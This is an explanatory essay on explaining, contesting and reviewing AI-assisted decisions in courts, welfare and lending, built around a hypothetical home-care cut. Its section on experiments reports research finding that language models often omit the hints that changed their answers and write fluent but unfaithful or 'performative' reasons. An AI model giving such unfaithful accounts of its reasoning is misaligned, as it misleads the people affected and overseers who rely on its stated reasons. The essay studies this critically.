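Federal courts have issued AI-assisted drafts without proper checks. An intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT to help prepare an order, and a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi used Perplexity for another. The errors included misquoted state law, invented quotations and references to people who did not appear in the case. Both judges told a Senate inquiry that the decisions had not gone through their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). ABA Journal's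 *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both withdrew the decisions after litigants pointed out the errors.

Longer reasons would not help. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a 200-page preamble to the revision of a single American air-quality limit, although the law asks for a "concise general statement". People wrote that preamble at great expense. A language model could attach ten pages to every home care decision for almost nothing, and Hale would have to work out which sentence mattered.

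### A human who departs from the recommendation

Suppose the caseworker remembers that Hale dropped a hot pan twice last year and keeps Hale at 32 hours. If the county requires the caseworker to explain why she departed from the recommendation, her reasons are more likely to be real than the ones in the draft, because something led her to reject it. She could still be hiding her motive. Perhaps she likes Hale, or distrusts computers, and found a respectable reason afterwards. But she made the decision and wrote the reasons herself, and a supervisor can question her about them.

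Requiring reasons only for departures makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. In Nevada's plan, a referee who agrees with the draft signs it. One who disagrees revises it, and the department investigates the discrepancy. Suppose agreement takes five minutes and disagreement still takes three hours. A referee who disagrees with one draft in ten then spends 45 minutes on nine agreements and 180 minutes on one disagreement, which is 80% of her time. A long queue of cases gives her a strong incentive to find that tenth draft convincing too.

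The investigations could reveal faults in the model. Also investigating a random sample of agreements would reveal more faults and remove some of the pressure to agree. The county should be careful about what it asks a dissenting caseworker to show. She can explain why Hale needs 32 hours, but not what is wrong with a score if she doesn't know how the model produced it.

### Experiments on models' stated reasons

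A signed draft would be less of a problem if a model's stated reasons reliably showed what had led to its recommendation. Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention the hint.

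*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six types of hint. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did, so a deployer would have to test the particular model it uses.

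Reasoning models write working text, which users may not see, before giving a final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the working text but only about 28.6% of the answers. Hale's letter is like the final answer, so a county that keeps only the letter may lose much of the evidence about what influenced the letter. The size of the gap is uncertain because a keyword search can count a passage that mentions a hint without treating it as a reason for the answer.

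The overall rates are uncertain too. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Agreement between methods was lowest for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, with a kappa as low as 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These are also the hints most similar to a county's instruction to justify a cut.

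Models may also report some influences much more often than others. Young describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a model reports such an unrepresentative sample of the influences on it, Hale can't infer much from what her letter leaves out.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning in cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. After statements about what the answer was based on were removed, the remaining reasoning was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly when its answer did. Some of the overlap is expected, since two judges who disagreed about Hale would both describe her illness and the nurse's visit. But reasoning that fits either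 answer equally well can hardly have determined which one the model gave.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers insert errors, replace the reasoning with filler, or ask for an answer without reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, which a model keeps writing long after its answer has stopped changing.

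Hale's draft is an extreme case of model reasoning that wasn't needed to reach the result. The county gave the model the result and asked for reasons, so the reasons can't have influenced the result, and even a better model wouldn't change that.

If the model chose the recommendation itself, the county could test its stated reason. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a model recommended 20 hours, citing Hale's ability to prepare a meal. The county could change that one answer on the form and run the model again. If it still recommended 20 hours, the ability to cook was not decisive. If it recommended 32, the stated reason mattered, though other, unstated facts might matter as well.

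These experiments mostly use planted hints and questions with a fixed set of answers, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often a draft about home care would be unfaithful. They do show that a deployer should not treat fluent reasons as evidence of what influenced the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that the behavioural studies it reviews do not examine the model's internal workings, so a model that passes them might still have been influenced by a factor nobody thought to vary.

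### Are human judges any better?

John Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, think it is a double standard to demand more from machines than from judges, whose reasons may also be rationalisations. Psychology offers some support for the comparison. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study quite similar to a hint experiment, but with human participants. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, yet none mentioned its position when asked why.

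The parallel holds for one important purpose, which is judging whether the cut is right. Hale can check the claim that she can cook against what happens in her kitchen, regardless of who wrote it or why. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* accepts that a legal explanation gives a normative justification rather than a causal account, so it doesn't require a scan of the judge's brain. If the only question is whether the cut is right, there may be no need to inspect the inside of a neural network either.

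The parallel is weaker for other purposes. A judge who can't write a convincing reason for her decision can change it before she issues it, and she is held to her reasons in later cases. The language model would produce an equally fluent argument for 32 hours if the county changed one line of its instructions.

A county can also have a model decide Hale's case again in seconds with one fact changed, while a judge would remember the first decision. People tolerate uncertainty about judges' motives partly because they have no good way to remove it. That excuse is much weaker for a model, so a stricter standard for its reasons may be fair. But it would be unfair to reject a model for failing a test that the caseworker would also fail, unless the model's errors were worse or harder to correct.

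### Three design questions

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that involve AI, but doesn't settle what kind of explanation they should get. Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether the explanation should be general or specific to the case, whether it must be faithful or merely plausible, and whether courts should choose a more interpretable system even if it is less accurate. They work out what each account of procedural value implies.

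| Account | General or specific? | Faithful or plausible? | Less accuracy for interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error as a cost (Posner) | Specific, if worth the expense | Faithful, if worth the expense | Only if total costs fall |
| Error as moral harm (Dworkin) | Specific | Faithful | Not if the risk of wrong decisions rises |
| Dignitarian | Specific | Plausible is enough | Not required |
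| Relational | Specific and easy to understand | Plausible can be enough | No clear answer |
| Metikoš and van Domselaar | Specific | Faithful | Yes, in some cases |

On all the accounts, an explanation of the particular decision is better than a general one, because general information about a system doesn't help someone argue about her own case. ADELE, the pilot that predicts outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can't explain how it reached a particular prediction, so it provides a general description instead. In INACIA, the Brazilian system that sorts cases by legal merit, a language model classifies the case and then gives specific reasons. But the hint experiments show that specific reasons may still be unfaithful.

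The accounts disagree more about faithfulness, or whether the stated reasons must be the real ones. The two error accounts require this, but the dignitarian account does not. The relational account could accept a plausible but unfaithful explanation from an authority that is motivated to be fair, since Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that conveying trustworthiness does not necessarily require honesty. Metikoš and van Domselaar reject this result because they think such an explanation could pacify people while the injustice continued.

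Faithful explanations of complex models are hard to produce. A popular method called LIME slightly changes the inputs for one case, records how the output changes, and uses the results to build a simple model of how the system behaves near that case. The simple model may be right about Hale but wrong about her neighbour. Contradictory explanations can also fit the same system equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. For these reasons, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers to call such explanations approximations and recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

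Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, though Rudin argues that for predicting reoffending they can do as well as opaque ones. Where accuracy is lost, Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that people who understand the system may make up for it by finding mistakes. Suppose an opaque model gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong and nobody can identify its errors, while a simpler model gets 100 wrong. If at least 20 of those 100 people get their decisions corrected, and challenges cause no new errors, the simpler model leaves no more wrong decisions than the opaque one. This seems achievable where people have help, but those whose decisions stay wrong would probably include the people with the least money, time and skill to complain. A deployer that chooses the simpler model so that people can contest its decisions therefore has to make sure they are able to do so.

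Hale's county doesn't face this trade-off. Its scoring model is a list of points, so ordinary software could fill in a letter stating which answer moved her to a lower band. That letter would be specific and faithful, and would cost the county almost nothing. The county used two paragraphs from a language model instead, perhaps because they sound more like a judgment. The shorter letter would still need a justification for the rule that 38 points means 20 hours.

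### Rules for mixed authorship

A deployer that wants to keep using drafts can at least record who contributed what. The most informative record would be the caseworker's provisional view, written before she sees the score or the draft. She would read the nurse's form and anything Hale had sent, then enter a number of hours with a sentence or two of reasons. Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on a similar order of events in the case of the judge who consulted ChatGPT.

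A caseworker's provisional view in one file can show that she had grounds of her own, and her views across many files can show how much the drafts influence her. Suppose her first view differs from the draft in 50 of 200 files, and she then follows the draft in 48 of those 50. The drafts may be better than her first views, but the county would have good reason to check some of the 48 files. Requiring provisional views takes up some of the time that the drafts were supposed to save, and a caseworker may stick to her first view out of pride or write something too vague to be wrong. A county could limit these problems by requiring provisional views only for proposed cuts and a random sample of other files.

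A person also needs to write the final reasons where they matter most. Pasquale argues that in many cases a person should state the reasons in response to the applicant's arguments. In Hale's case, a template could state her score and the language model could summarise the rules, but the caseworker would write the paragraph about the bad days. She would also check every fact in the draft against its source. Reuters reports that Neals's chambers adopted a written AI policy and a stronger review process after the withdrawn opinion. That is a sensible minimum, but checking quotations doesn't establish whose reasons a decision gives.

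The file should preserve the prompt, the original draft and the caseworker's edits, so that a reviewer can see whether she changed the draft. Caputo also proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that documents each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions as part of the official record. The version matters because a county that updates its model in June may be unable to reproduce a recommendation from May. The dossier would help a reviewer judge whether the system was fit for its task, but the reviewer would still need Hale's file to find out why she lost her hours.

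The law professor Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" of whether officials merely rubber-stamp what is put before them. He doubts that they would work well, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify and the audits cost money. He also notes that people with the power to impose such checks do not always want them. Hale's county saves money when its caseworkers sign quickly, so it has little reason to look for evidence that they sign without thinking. Hale has a stronger interest in finding that evidence, and she could look for it herself if she received the provisional view and the edited draft along with her letter.

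## Contestability: challenging a decision as wrong

Suppose the caseworker's first view and the edited draft convince Hale that the cut was a mistake. She then needs a way to get it changed. Most scholars who write about contestability agree that people in her position should have one, but disagree about what it includes.

### Four definitions

Huang and Grote (2026) give the narrowest definition in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that someone revoke a past decision about them. "Revoke" is their shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun. The information has to be compelling enough to meet their "triggering" standard, which means that it shows a serious possibility of error, so that someone has to review the decision. It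 doesn't have to meet their "overturn" standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision.

Huang and Grote's definition leaves out complaints about the system as a whole, such as an objection to the county scoring people at all. They also assume that the machine decides alone. When a human has the final say, the person affected also has to find out what the human did with the output. Huang and Grote set aside this harder problem, which is the one Hale faces.

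*Contestable AI by design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) defines a contestable system much more broadly, as one that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle. This would cover an objection Hale made to the question about meals before the county bought the software. But the definition is so broad that a county could call its system contestable because it consulted residents two years ago, even if Hale has no way to get her hours back.

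Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, starts from the legal right to have a human intervene. People may lack the information they need to use this right, and the human who intervenes may add their own biases. Almada therefore argues that developers should treat the means to contest a decision as a requirement at every stage of building and running a system.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the legal philosopher Claudio Sarra describes contestability as a dialectical exchange between the decision-maker and the person affected. This adds a duty to answer, which a web form that silently recalculates a score would not meet. But even a sincere exchange can change nothing, so for Hale's purposes it must include the power to correct the decision.

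### Recourse, appeal and explanation

Hale's kitchen is hard to use on bad days, so she asks a bank for $8,000 to refit it. The bank's model refuses the loan, partly because of two missed credit card payments that belong to another Joan Hale. Recourse would mean learning how to get a different answer next time, perhaps by paying the card on time for a year, but that doesn't help her because she doesn't own the card. To contest the refusal, she has to show that the missed payments aren't hers.

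People seeking recourse want to change a future decision, while people contesting a decision want to change a past one, so they need different information. Good recourse advice mentions only things a person can change, such as savings or work experience. The most useful facts for contesting a decision are often those a person can't change, such as race or age, because the deployer may have had no right to use them. Huang and Grote conclude that a single explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes. They also point out that recourse assumes cooperation, whereas a deployer may prefer that nobody discovers its mistakes.

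An appeal is a formal procedure for opposing a decision. Some scholars count appeal and recourse as forms of contestability, but a person can have a right to appeal without much practical ability to win. Teachers in Houston had a right to a hearing and to cross-examine witnesses, but no witness could explain the teachers' scores. Contestation can also happen without an appeal, for example if the nurse corrects the form while still in Hale's kitchen.

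Someone contesting a decision also needs to know whether it broke a rule, which an explanation alone doesn't show. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline because the cheaper seats had sold out first and prices in each seat class were comparable with previous years. A full account of the algorithm would not have settled either point without a rule to compare it with.

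### What a legal right to contest can contain

In 2021 the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban asked what a right to contest AI decisions should look like. They noted that American proposals had mostly favoured audits and impact assessments over rights for individuals. They compared existing rights to contest along two dimensions. The first is whether the right is a rule, with its content fixed in advance, or a standard, to be worked out case by case. The second is whether the right is mainly procedural or also comes with substantive law about who should win.

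| | Mainly procedural | With a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | American copyright law sets out steps for taking down online material and for restoring it | The US Fair Credit Billing Act sets out steps for disputing a credit card charge and protects the cardholder during the dispute |
| Standard | EU data protection law lets people contest certain automated decisions but says little about how | The EU "right to be forgotten" lets people have search results about them removed, after someone weighs their interest against the public's |

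If Hale had only a procedural standard, the county could decide what "contesting" involves. A procedural rule might require the county to answer within 30 days and keep her care at 32 hours until it does. A substantive right could also state that a person who can cook only on some days counts as unable to cook. Rules like these are easier to apply to thousands of cases, but they work less well for complaints that nobody foresaw.

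### Three decisions that can come apart

All these rights presuppose that a decision can be wrong, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give this a formal meaning. Their account suits the loan better than the home care, because it needs a yes-or-no fact that the deployer cares about but can't observe. For the bank, the fact is whether Hale would repay. Let *y* be 1 if she would and 0 if she would not. They then define three decisions:

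- The normatively correct decision is to lend if *y* = 1. It is what the bank would do if it knew the future.
- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if *p*(*x*) > τ. Here *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with Hale's features *x* repays, and τ is the threshold the bank has chosen.
- The actual decision is to lend if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* are the features in the bank's records, which may contain mistakes.

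"Normatively correct" means correct by the bank's own aims, whether or not those aims are good. The first two decisions can differ even if the bank makes no mistakes. If 90% of people like Hale repay and the bank's threshold is 80%, it should lend to her on the evidence it has, but she might still lose her job and default.

Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish four levels of contestability. The higher the level a person can establish, the stronger her grounds for reversal.

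| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the fact itself: the bank refuses Hale, who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what her true features warrant |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some possible applicant similar to her |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some possible applicant similar to her |

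### Explanations that locate an error nearby

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions by letting them compare an explanation with common sense and object where the two conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for three popular explanation methods, such a conflict establishes only the two lowest levels, even if the person's common sense is right.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have produced a different decision. In one example, a model trained on German credit records refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. If two applications this similar deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Suppose Hale is refused a loan and learns that the bank would have lent her a slightly larger amount, $8,100. If only 74%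 of people like her repay either amount, and the bank requires a repayment rate of at least 80%, it should refuse both. The mistake Hale has found is the approval of the larger loan, so correcting it would not get her the smaller one.

For the same German applicant, LIME's simple local model gave the requested amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money improves one's chances. If the simple model fits closely enough and larger loans are riskier, some of the system's estimates near this applicant must be wrong. But an estimate can be wrong without affecting the decision. A bank that puts Hale's chance of repaying at 70% when it is really 75% will refuse her either way.

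Anchors looks for conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. In one example, a model predicted bad credit for all 83 records with a low current account rating and a loan of more than 31.5 months. Someone might believe that applicants with good savings should get long loans anyway. Ten of the 83 records also showed good savings, so if this belief is right, the model is wrong about those ten people. An applicant without good savings learns nothing from this about her own refusal. An applicant with good savings has a better argument, but the bank can dispute the belief behind it by pointing to her debts.

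These results count less against explanations if the aim is to obtain a review. A bank that refuses 1,344 and accepts 1,382 should at least have someone look at the file. The conflict may well meet Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review but not the standard for overturning the decision.

Discrimination is an important exception, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside because they consider only errors of fact and estimation. If "you would have got an interview if you had been white" is true of a hiring model, that can be enough to contest the rejection, however well the model predicts performance. Other cases need further evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination claim over personality tests that screened him out of low-skill service jobs. The counterfactual in his case is that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would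 also have to show that his illness explained the result and had little to do with the work.

A person contesting a decision needs the right counterfactual, but many are true of any one decision. A rejected applicant might have succeeded with another year's experience, and also if he had been white. The employer could tell him only about the experience, a practice that the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. Testing each feature separately isn't enough to rule out discrimination, because being white or being a man might make no difference alone while being a white man does. If the employer is not allowed to use three features, and each has one alternative value to test, a full check has to query seven combinations. With ten features, it has to query 1,023.

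Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to put their own questions to the model. The deployer would have to limit the number of questions, since enough answers can let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. They also propose providing case workers who know which questions to ask. This seems sensible, but it removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals, which is that they are easy to provide and need no expert.

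### Hale's loan and three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. Suppose the bank lends when the estimated chance of repayment is above 80%, and its model estimates Hale's at 74%.

**A wrong feature value.** Hale sees her file and proves that the two missed payments belong to someone else. The bank reruns the model with no missed payments and gets 86%, so it should lend. To refuse, it would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. If the new estimate were 79%, correcting the mistake would not change the decision. Hale therefore needs to see her record and to have the model rerun once it is corrected. Huang and Grote point out that asking people to confirm their data finds such errors more reliably than sending them counterfactuals, which may not mention the wrong entry.

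**Equally good models that disagree.** Now suppose the payments really were hers. The bank's model depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that started its training. The bank trains 100 models by the same process, and all of them perform well enough to use. 38 would approve Hale's loan and 62 would reject it. If her features warrant a loan, 62 of the models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 38 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 38% chance of being wrong.

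This figure describes how the bank chooses a model, not the probability that the bank was wrong to refuse Hale. If her features warrant a refusal, the 38 models that would lend to her are wrong and the bank treated her correctly. She can still argue that the bank has no good reason to prefer a model that refuses her to one that doesn't. Her argument would be stronger if 62 of the models would lend to her and the bank happened to be using one of the other 38.

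The spread of the estimates also matters. If all 100 fall between 77% and 83%, Hale is a borderline applicant, and a bank that lent to everyone like her would take more risk than it had chosen to. If they range from 45% to 95%, the bank knows very little about her and should find out more before it decides. In both cases, disagreement seems a better reason to review the file again than to approve the loan automatically.

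**Neglected overruling evidence.** Finally, suppose the record is right, the models agree and 74% of applicants with Hale's recorded features do repay. Hale also has a letter from a charity that will pay off half the loan when the kitchen is finished, but the model has no field for such grants. Among applicants with the same recorded features and a grant like hers, 90% repay. The bank was right to refuse Hale on the facts it had, but it should lend once it takes the grant into account.

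A real bank would rarely have statistics on people with such letters, so Hale would have to persuade a person that the grant changes her chances enough. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes a similar recommendation for public benefits. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", applicants should be able to show necessity through factors that the automated system left out. An explanation can help someone decide what evidence to bring. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegans often get too little iron. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much, so he knows which fact the model is missing.

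Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of evidence with a proof that additional information, used in the best possible way, never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The result holds for a threshold of 50% but not in general. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 80% lends to 100 people, 81 of whom will repay, so that 19 of its decisions are wrong. New information then splits them into 50 people of whom 39 will repay (78%) and 50 of whom 42 will repay (84%). The bank now refuses the first group and makes 47 wrong decisions: 39 refusals of people who would have repaid and eight bad loans. The bank is still better off if a bad loan costs it four times as much as a missed good loan, which is what a threshold of 80% implies, but the 39 people are worse off. The argument therefore supports letting applicants submit extra evidence in their favour more than it supports deployers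 who want to collect more data about everyone.

Hale's bad days could support either kind of challenge, depending on the form's wording. If the form asks whether she can reliably prepare a meal, the nurse's tick is a wrong feature value, and correcting it restores her 41 points and her 32 hours. If it asks only whether she can prepare a meal, the tick is accurate, and her bad days are evidence the model leaves out. The caseworker would then have to judge how much they matter. The county wrote the form, so it has some control over which challenge Hale has to make.

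### Who chooses the norms and who has the models

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a deployer by its own principles and its own threshold. With a threshold of 80%, correcting the two payments gets Hale her loan. If the threshold were 90%, an estimate of 86% would still lead to a refusal, and she would need further evidence that she would repay, such as the charity's letter. Their account doesn't cover the complaint that 90% is too strict, and it can't detect unfairness in the world that produced the data. If discrimination makes it harder for some people to repay, a model that predicts this accurately is epistemically correct.

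Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people may also contest decisions on ethical grounds. They start from the deployer's norms because most disputes never reach a court, and a deployer will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles. This works best when both sides want the right answer. A bank loses money when it turns away someone who would repay, but Hale's county saves money when it wrongly cuts someone's care. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such adversarial cases for future work.

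The same concern applies to the "compliance contract" that Aler Tubella and colleagues propose. An organisation's developers and lawyers would translate the relevant law into precise conditions, and contested decisions would be checked against those conditions. One sample condition requires an airline to keep prices for a class of seat within 30% of the five-year average. An airline that wrote 60% instead would pass more easily. Aler Tubella and colleagues want regulators and users to take part where possible. The regulator's involvement seems essential, because its approval would make compliance with the contract enough to dismiss a complaint.

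A more practical objection is that applicants almost never have access to rival models. Hale has neither the data nor the skill to train 100 models. The bank could train them, but it has little reason to look for evidence against itself. It could also train only a few. Two models drawn from the bank's 100 would agree about Hale slightly more than half the time, and when they did, the bank could truthfully report that it had found no disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues would have the bank draw the rival models at random from the plausible ones, without regard to the applicant's features. Someone outside the bank would still have to check that it did so, and a regulator that trained the models itself might be more credible.

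They acknowledge that all this could be expensive and could expose trade secrets, but argue that if a deployer can't support contestation, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. The argument is strongest for measures that cost very little, such as showing Hale her record and rerunning the model once. Rival models cost more, and for some systems it isn't clear what they would be. If county officials chose the points on the home care checklist by hand, its rivals would be other defensible sets of points, and there is no agreed way to draw those at random.

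### What people say they need

Most of this work is theoretical, but Yurrita and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied people who might one day receive such a decision. They used a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed, which estimates the probability that someone is illegally renting out a home to tourists. In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their own homes, split equally between low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each read a letter that accused them of illegal renting, warned of penalties of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They also received an information sheet with an invented explanation of the result, in which the street counted most towards the suspicion, followed by the anonymity of the person who had reported them.

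All 21 participants wanted to know why the system had picked them out, but the list of weighted features did not satisfy them. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." The complaint is reasonable, since living on a certain street is not an offence. The participants wanted a specific accusation with proof, which they could accept or refute.

Participants' objections depended on the situation they imagined. Those who imagined that they had a licence expected to settle the matter by showing it. Some began to question the system itself when they imagined that they had never rented the home out, because it is hard to prove that something didn't happen. Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they didn't know how they would use the information. Only people with experience of AI fairness wanted to challenge details of the model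 or its development. A deployer that publishes only technical documentation would therefore help people who already know about AI, who need the least help.

Participants generally wanted a human to review their objection, and many wanted the reviewer to understand AI. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions on their behalf and would know about similar cases. They thought it would be more feasible to challenge the system itself as a group, partly because several wrongly accused people could look for a pattern that none of them could see alone. Yurrita and colleagues warn that public bodies may lack the staff to meet these needs, and that savings from the first decision may not cover the cost of handling objections.

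The sample was small, and every participant had a university degree, so people who struggle with official letters may need more support than these interviews suggest. The accusation was also hypothetical, and a few participants said they would not normally have read the information sheet. Larger studies in Yurrita's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), address part of this gap. In a crowdsourced experiment, explanations and appeal mechanisms made people see a decision process as fairer. Like the robot-court experiments, this one measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that anyone could get a wrong decision changed.

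The participants valued the right to contest a decision but thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One suggested that the city discuss its suspicions with people before issuing any warning. Another wanted city employees to contest the system's output before the city sent a letter.

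## Human review: when a person in the process is a real safeguard

A caseworker signs each letter before it goes out, so Hale's county could say that an employee already checks every cut. Whether the signature protects Hale depends on what the caseworker can do before she signs and whether she does it. The same is true of anyone who reopens the file after Hale complains.

### Five conditions

A review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to depart from the system's output, enough time, information the system lacks, the competence to judge the case, and independence from whoever made or relied on the first decision.

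The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes many reviews that failed these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients whose reported income didn't match their tax records. Employees had to review the notices, but targets for the number they issued left them too little time, and many let notices through without a proper check.

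The reviewer needs information that the system lacks. Suppose the model that scored Hale puts 95% of people in the right band. Before the caseworker learns anything else, the odds are 19 to 1 that a given score is right. She should override it only if she has evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to turn up when the score is wrong as when it is right. A vague feeling that Hale seemed frail won't meet that standard, but confirmation from Hale's doctor that on many days she can't lift a pan probably will. A reviewer who has only the nurse's form will rarely have a good reason to override the score.

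Competence is harder to define because of a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check its work. The problem is serious if the caseworker has to judge whether the score is a good prediction overall. It is less serious if her task is to find facts that the form left out, since she can do that without being better than the model at anything else.

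Many systems cannot recognise difficult cases, though deployers often assume that the system will pass them to a person. The EDPS thinks a welfare system should alert an employee when, for example, someone's income records conflict with what they declared. Hale's scoring model can't do this for illnesses that vary from day to day, so it gives her a 38 just as it would someone whose form was completely accurate.

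### Independence and the own-cause rule

The rule that no one may be a judge in his own cause is mainly about personal stakes in the outcome, such as the Lord Chancellor's shares in the *Dimes* case. A caseworker who reviews her own decision to cut Hale's hours also has a stake, because she can restore them only by admitting a mistake. So does a supervisor who has a savings target or who persuaded the county to buy the scoring model.

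Reviewers without a personal stake may still favour their employer. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer on the county's payroll may behave similarly, which is a reason to let Hale take her case to someone outside the county.

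Suppose an outside reviewer sees the same form and score as the original decision-maker. This satisfies the rule against judging one's own cause, but the review may still be of little use. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and a reviewer who gathers fresh evidence misses 30% of the mistakes, 30 wrong decisions remain. If a reviewer who starts from the same form and score misses 90%, 90 remain. Both reviewers are impartial, but only the first has evidence independent of the original decision.

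The second reviewer may also count the same evidence twice. She might see a tick for meals and a low score, and take the score as confirmation of the tick, even though the tick lowered the score. Experts make similar mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

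Suppose the county asks the language model that drafted the cut to review it. The own-cause rule, read literally, doesn't exclude the model, because it owns no shares and has no reputation to protect. But a second run on the same documents will tend to repeat the first run's mistakes. A human reviewer has much the same problem if she relies on that model to summarise Hale's complaint, because she won't see anything it leaves out.

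Using another company's model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents carried out a review of research, and an agent from a different model family audited samples of their work. The auditor mostly agreed with them, but the researchers caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. In Hale's case, any model would read the same tick. A reviewer, human or machine, adds little protection if whatever misled the first decider would also mislead the reviewer.

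### How people respond to algorithmic advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, she follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker makes an omission error if she never asks about Hale's bad days because the draft doesn't mention them, and a commission error if she reads about the dropped pans and signs the draft anyway.

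Experienced professionals make these errors too. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, whatever the radiologist's experience. Explanations don't reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

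In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and some evidence from Virginia that the scores' influence decreased over time. The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which varied whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor pretrial score, in 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael (2024) reports in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate.

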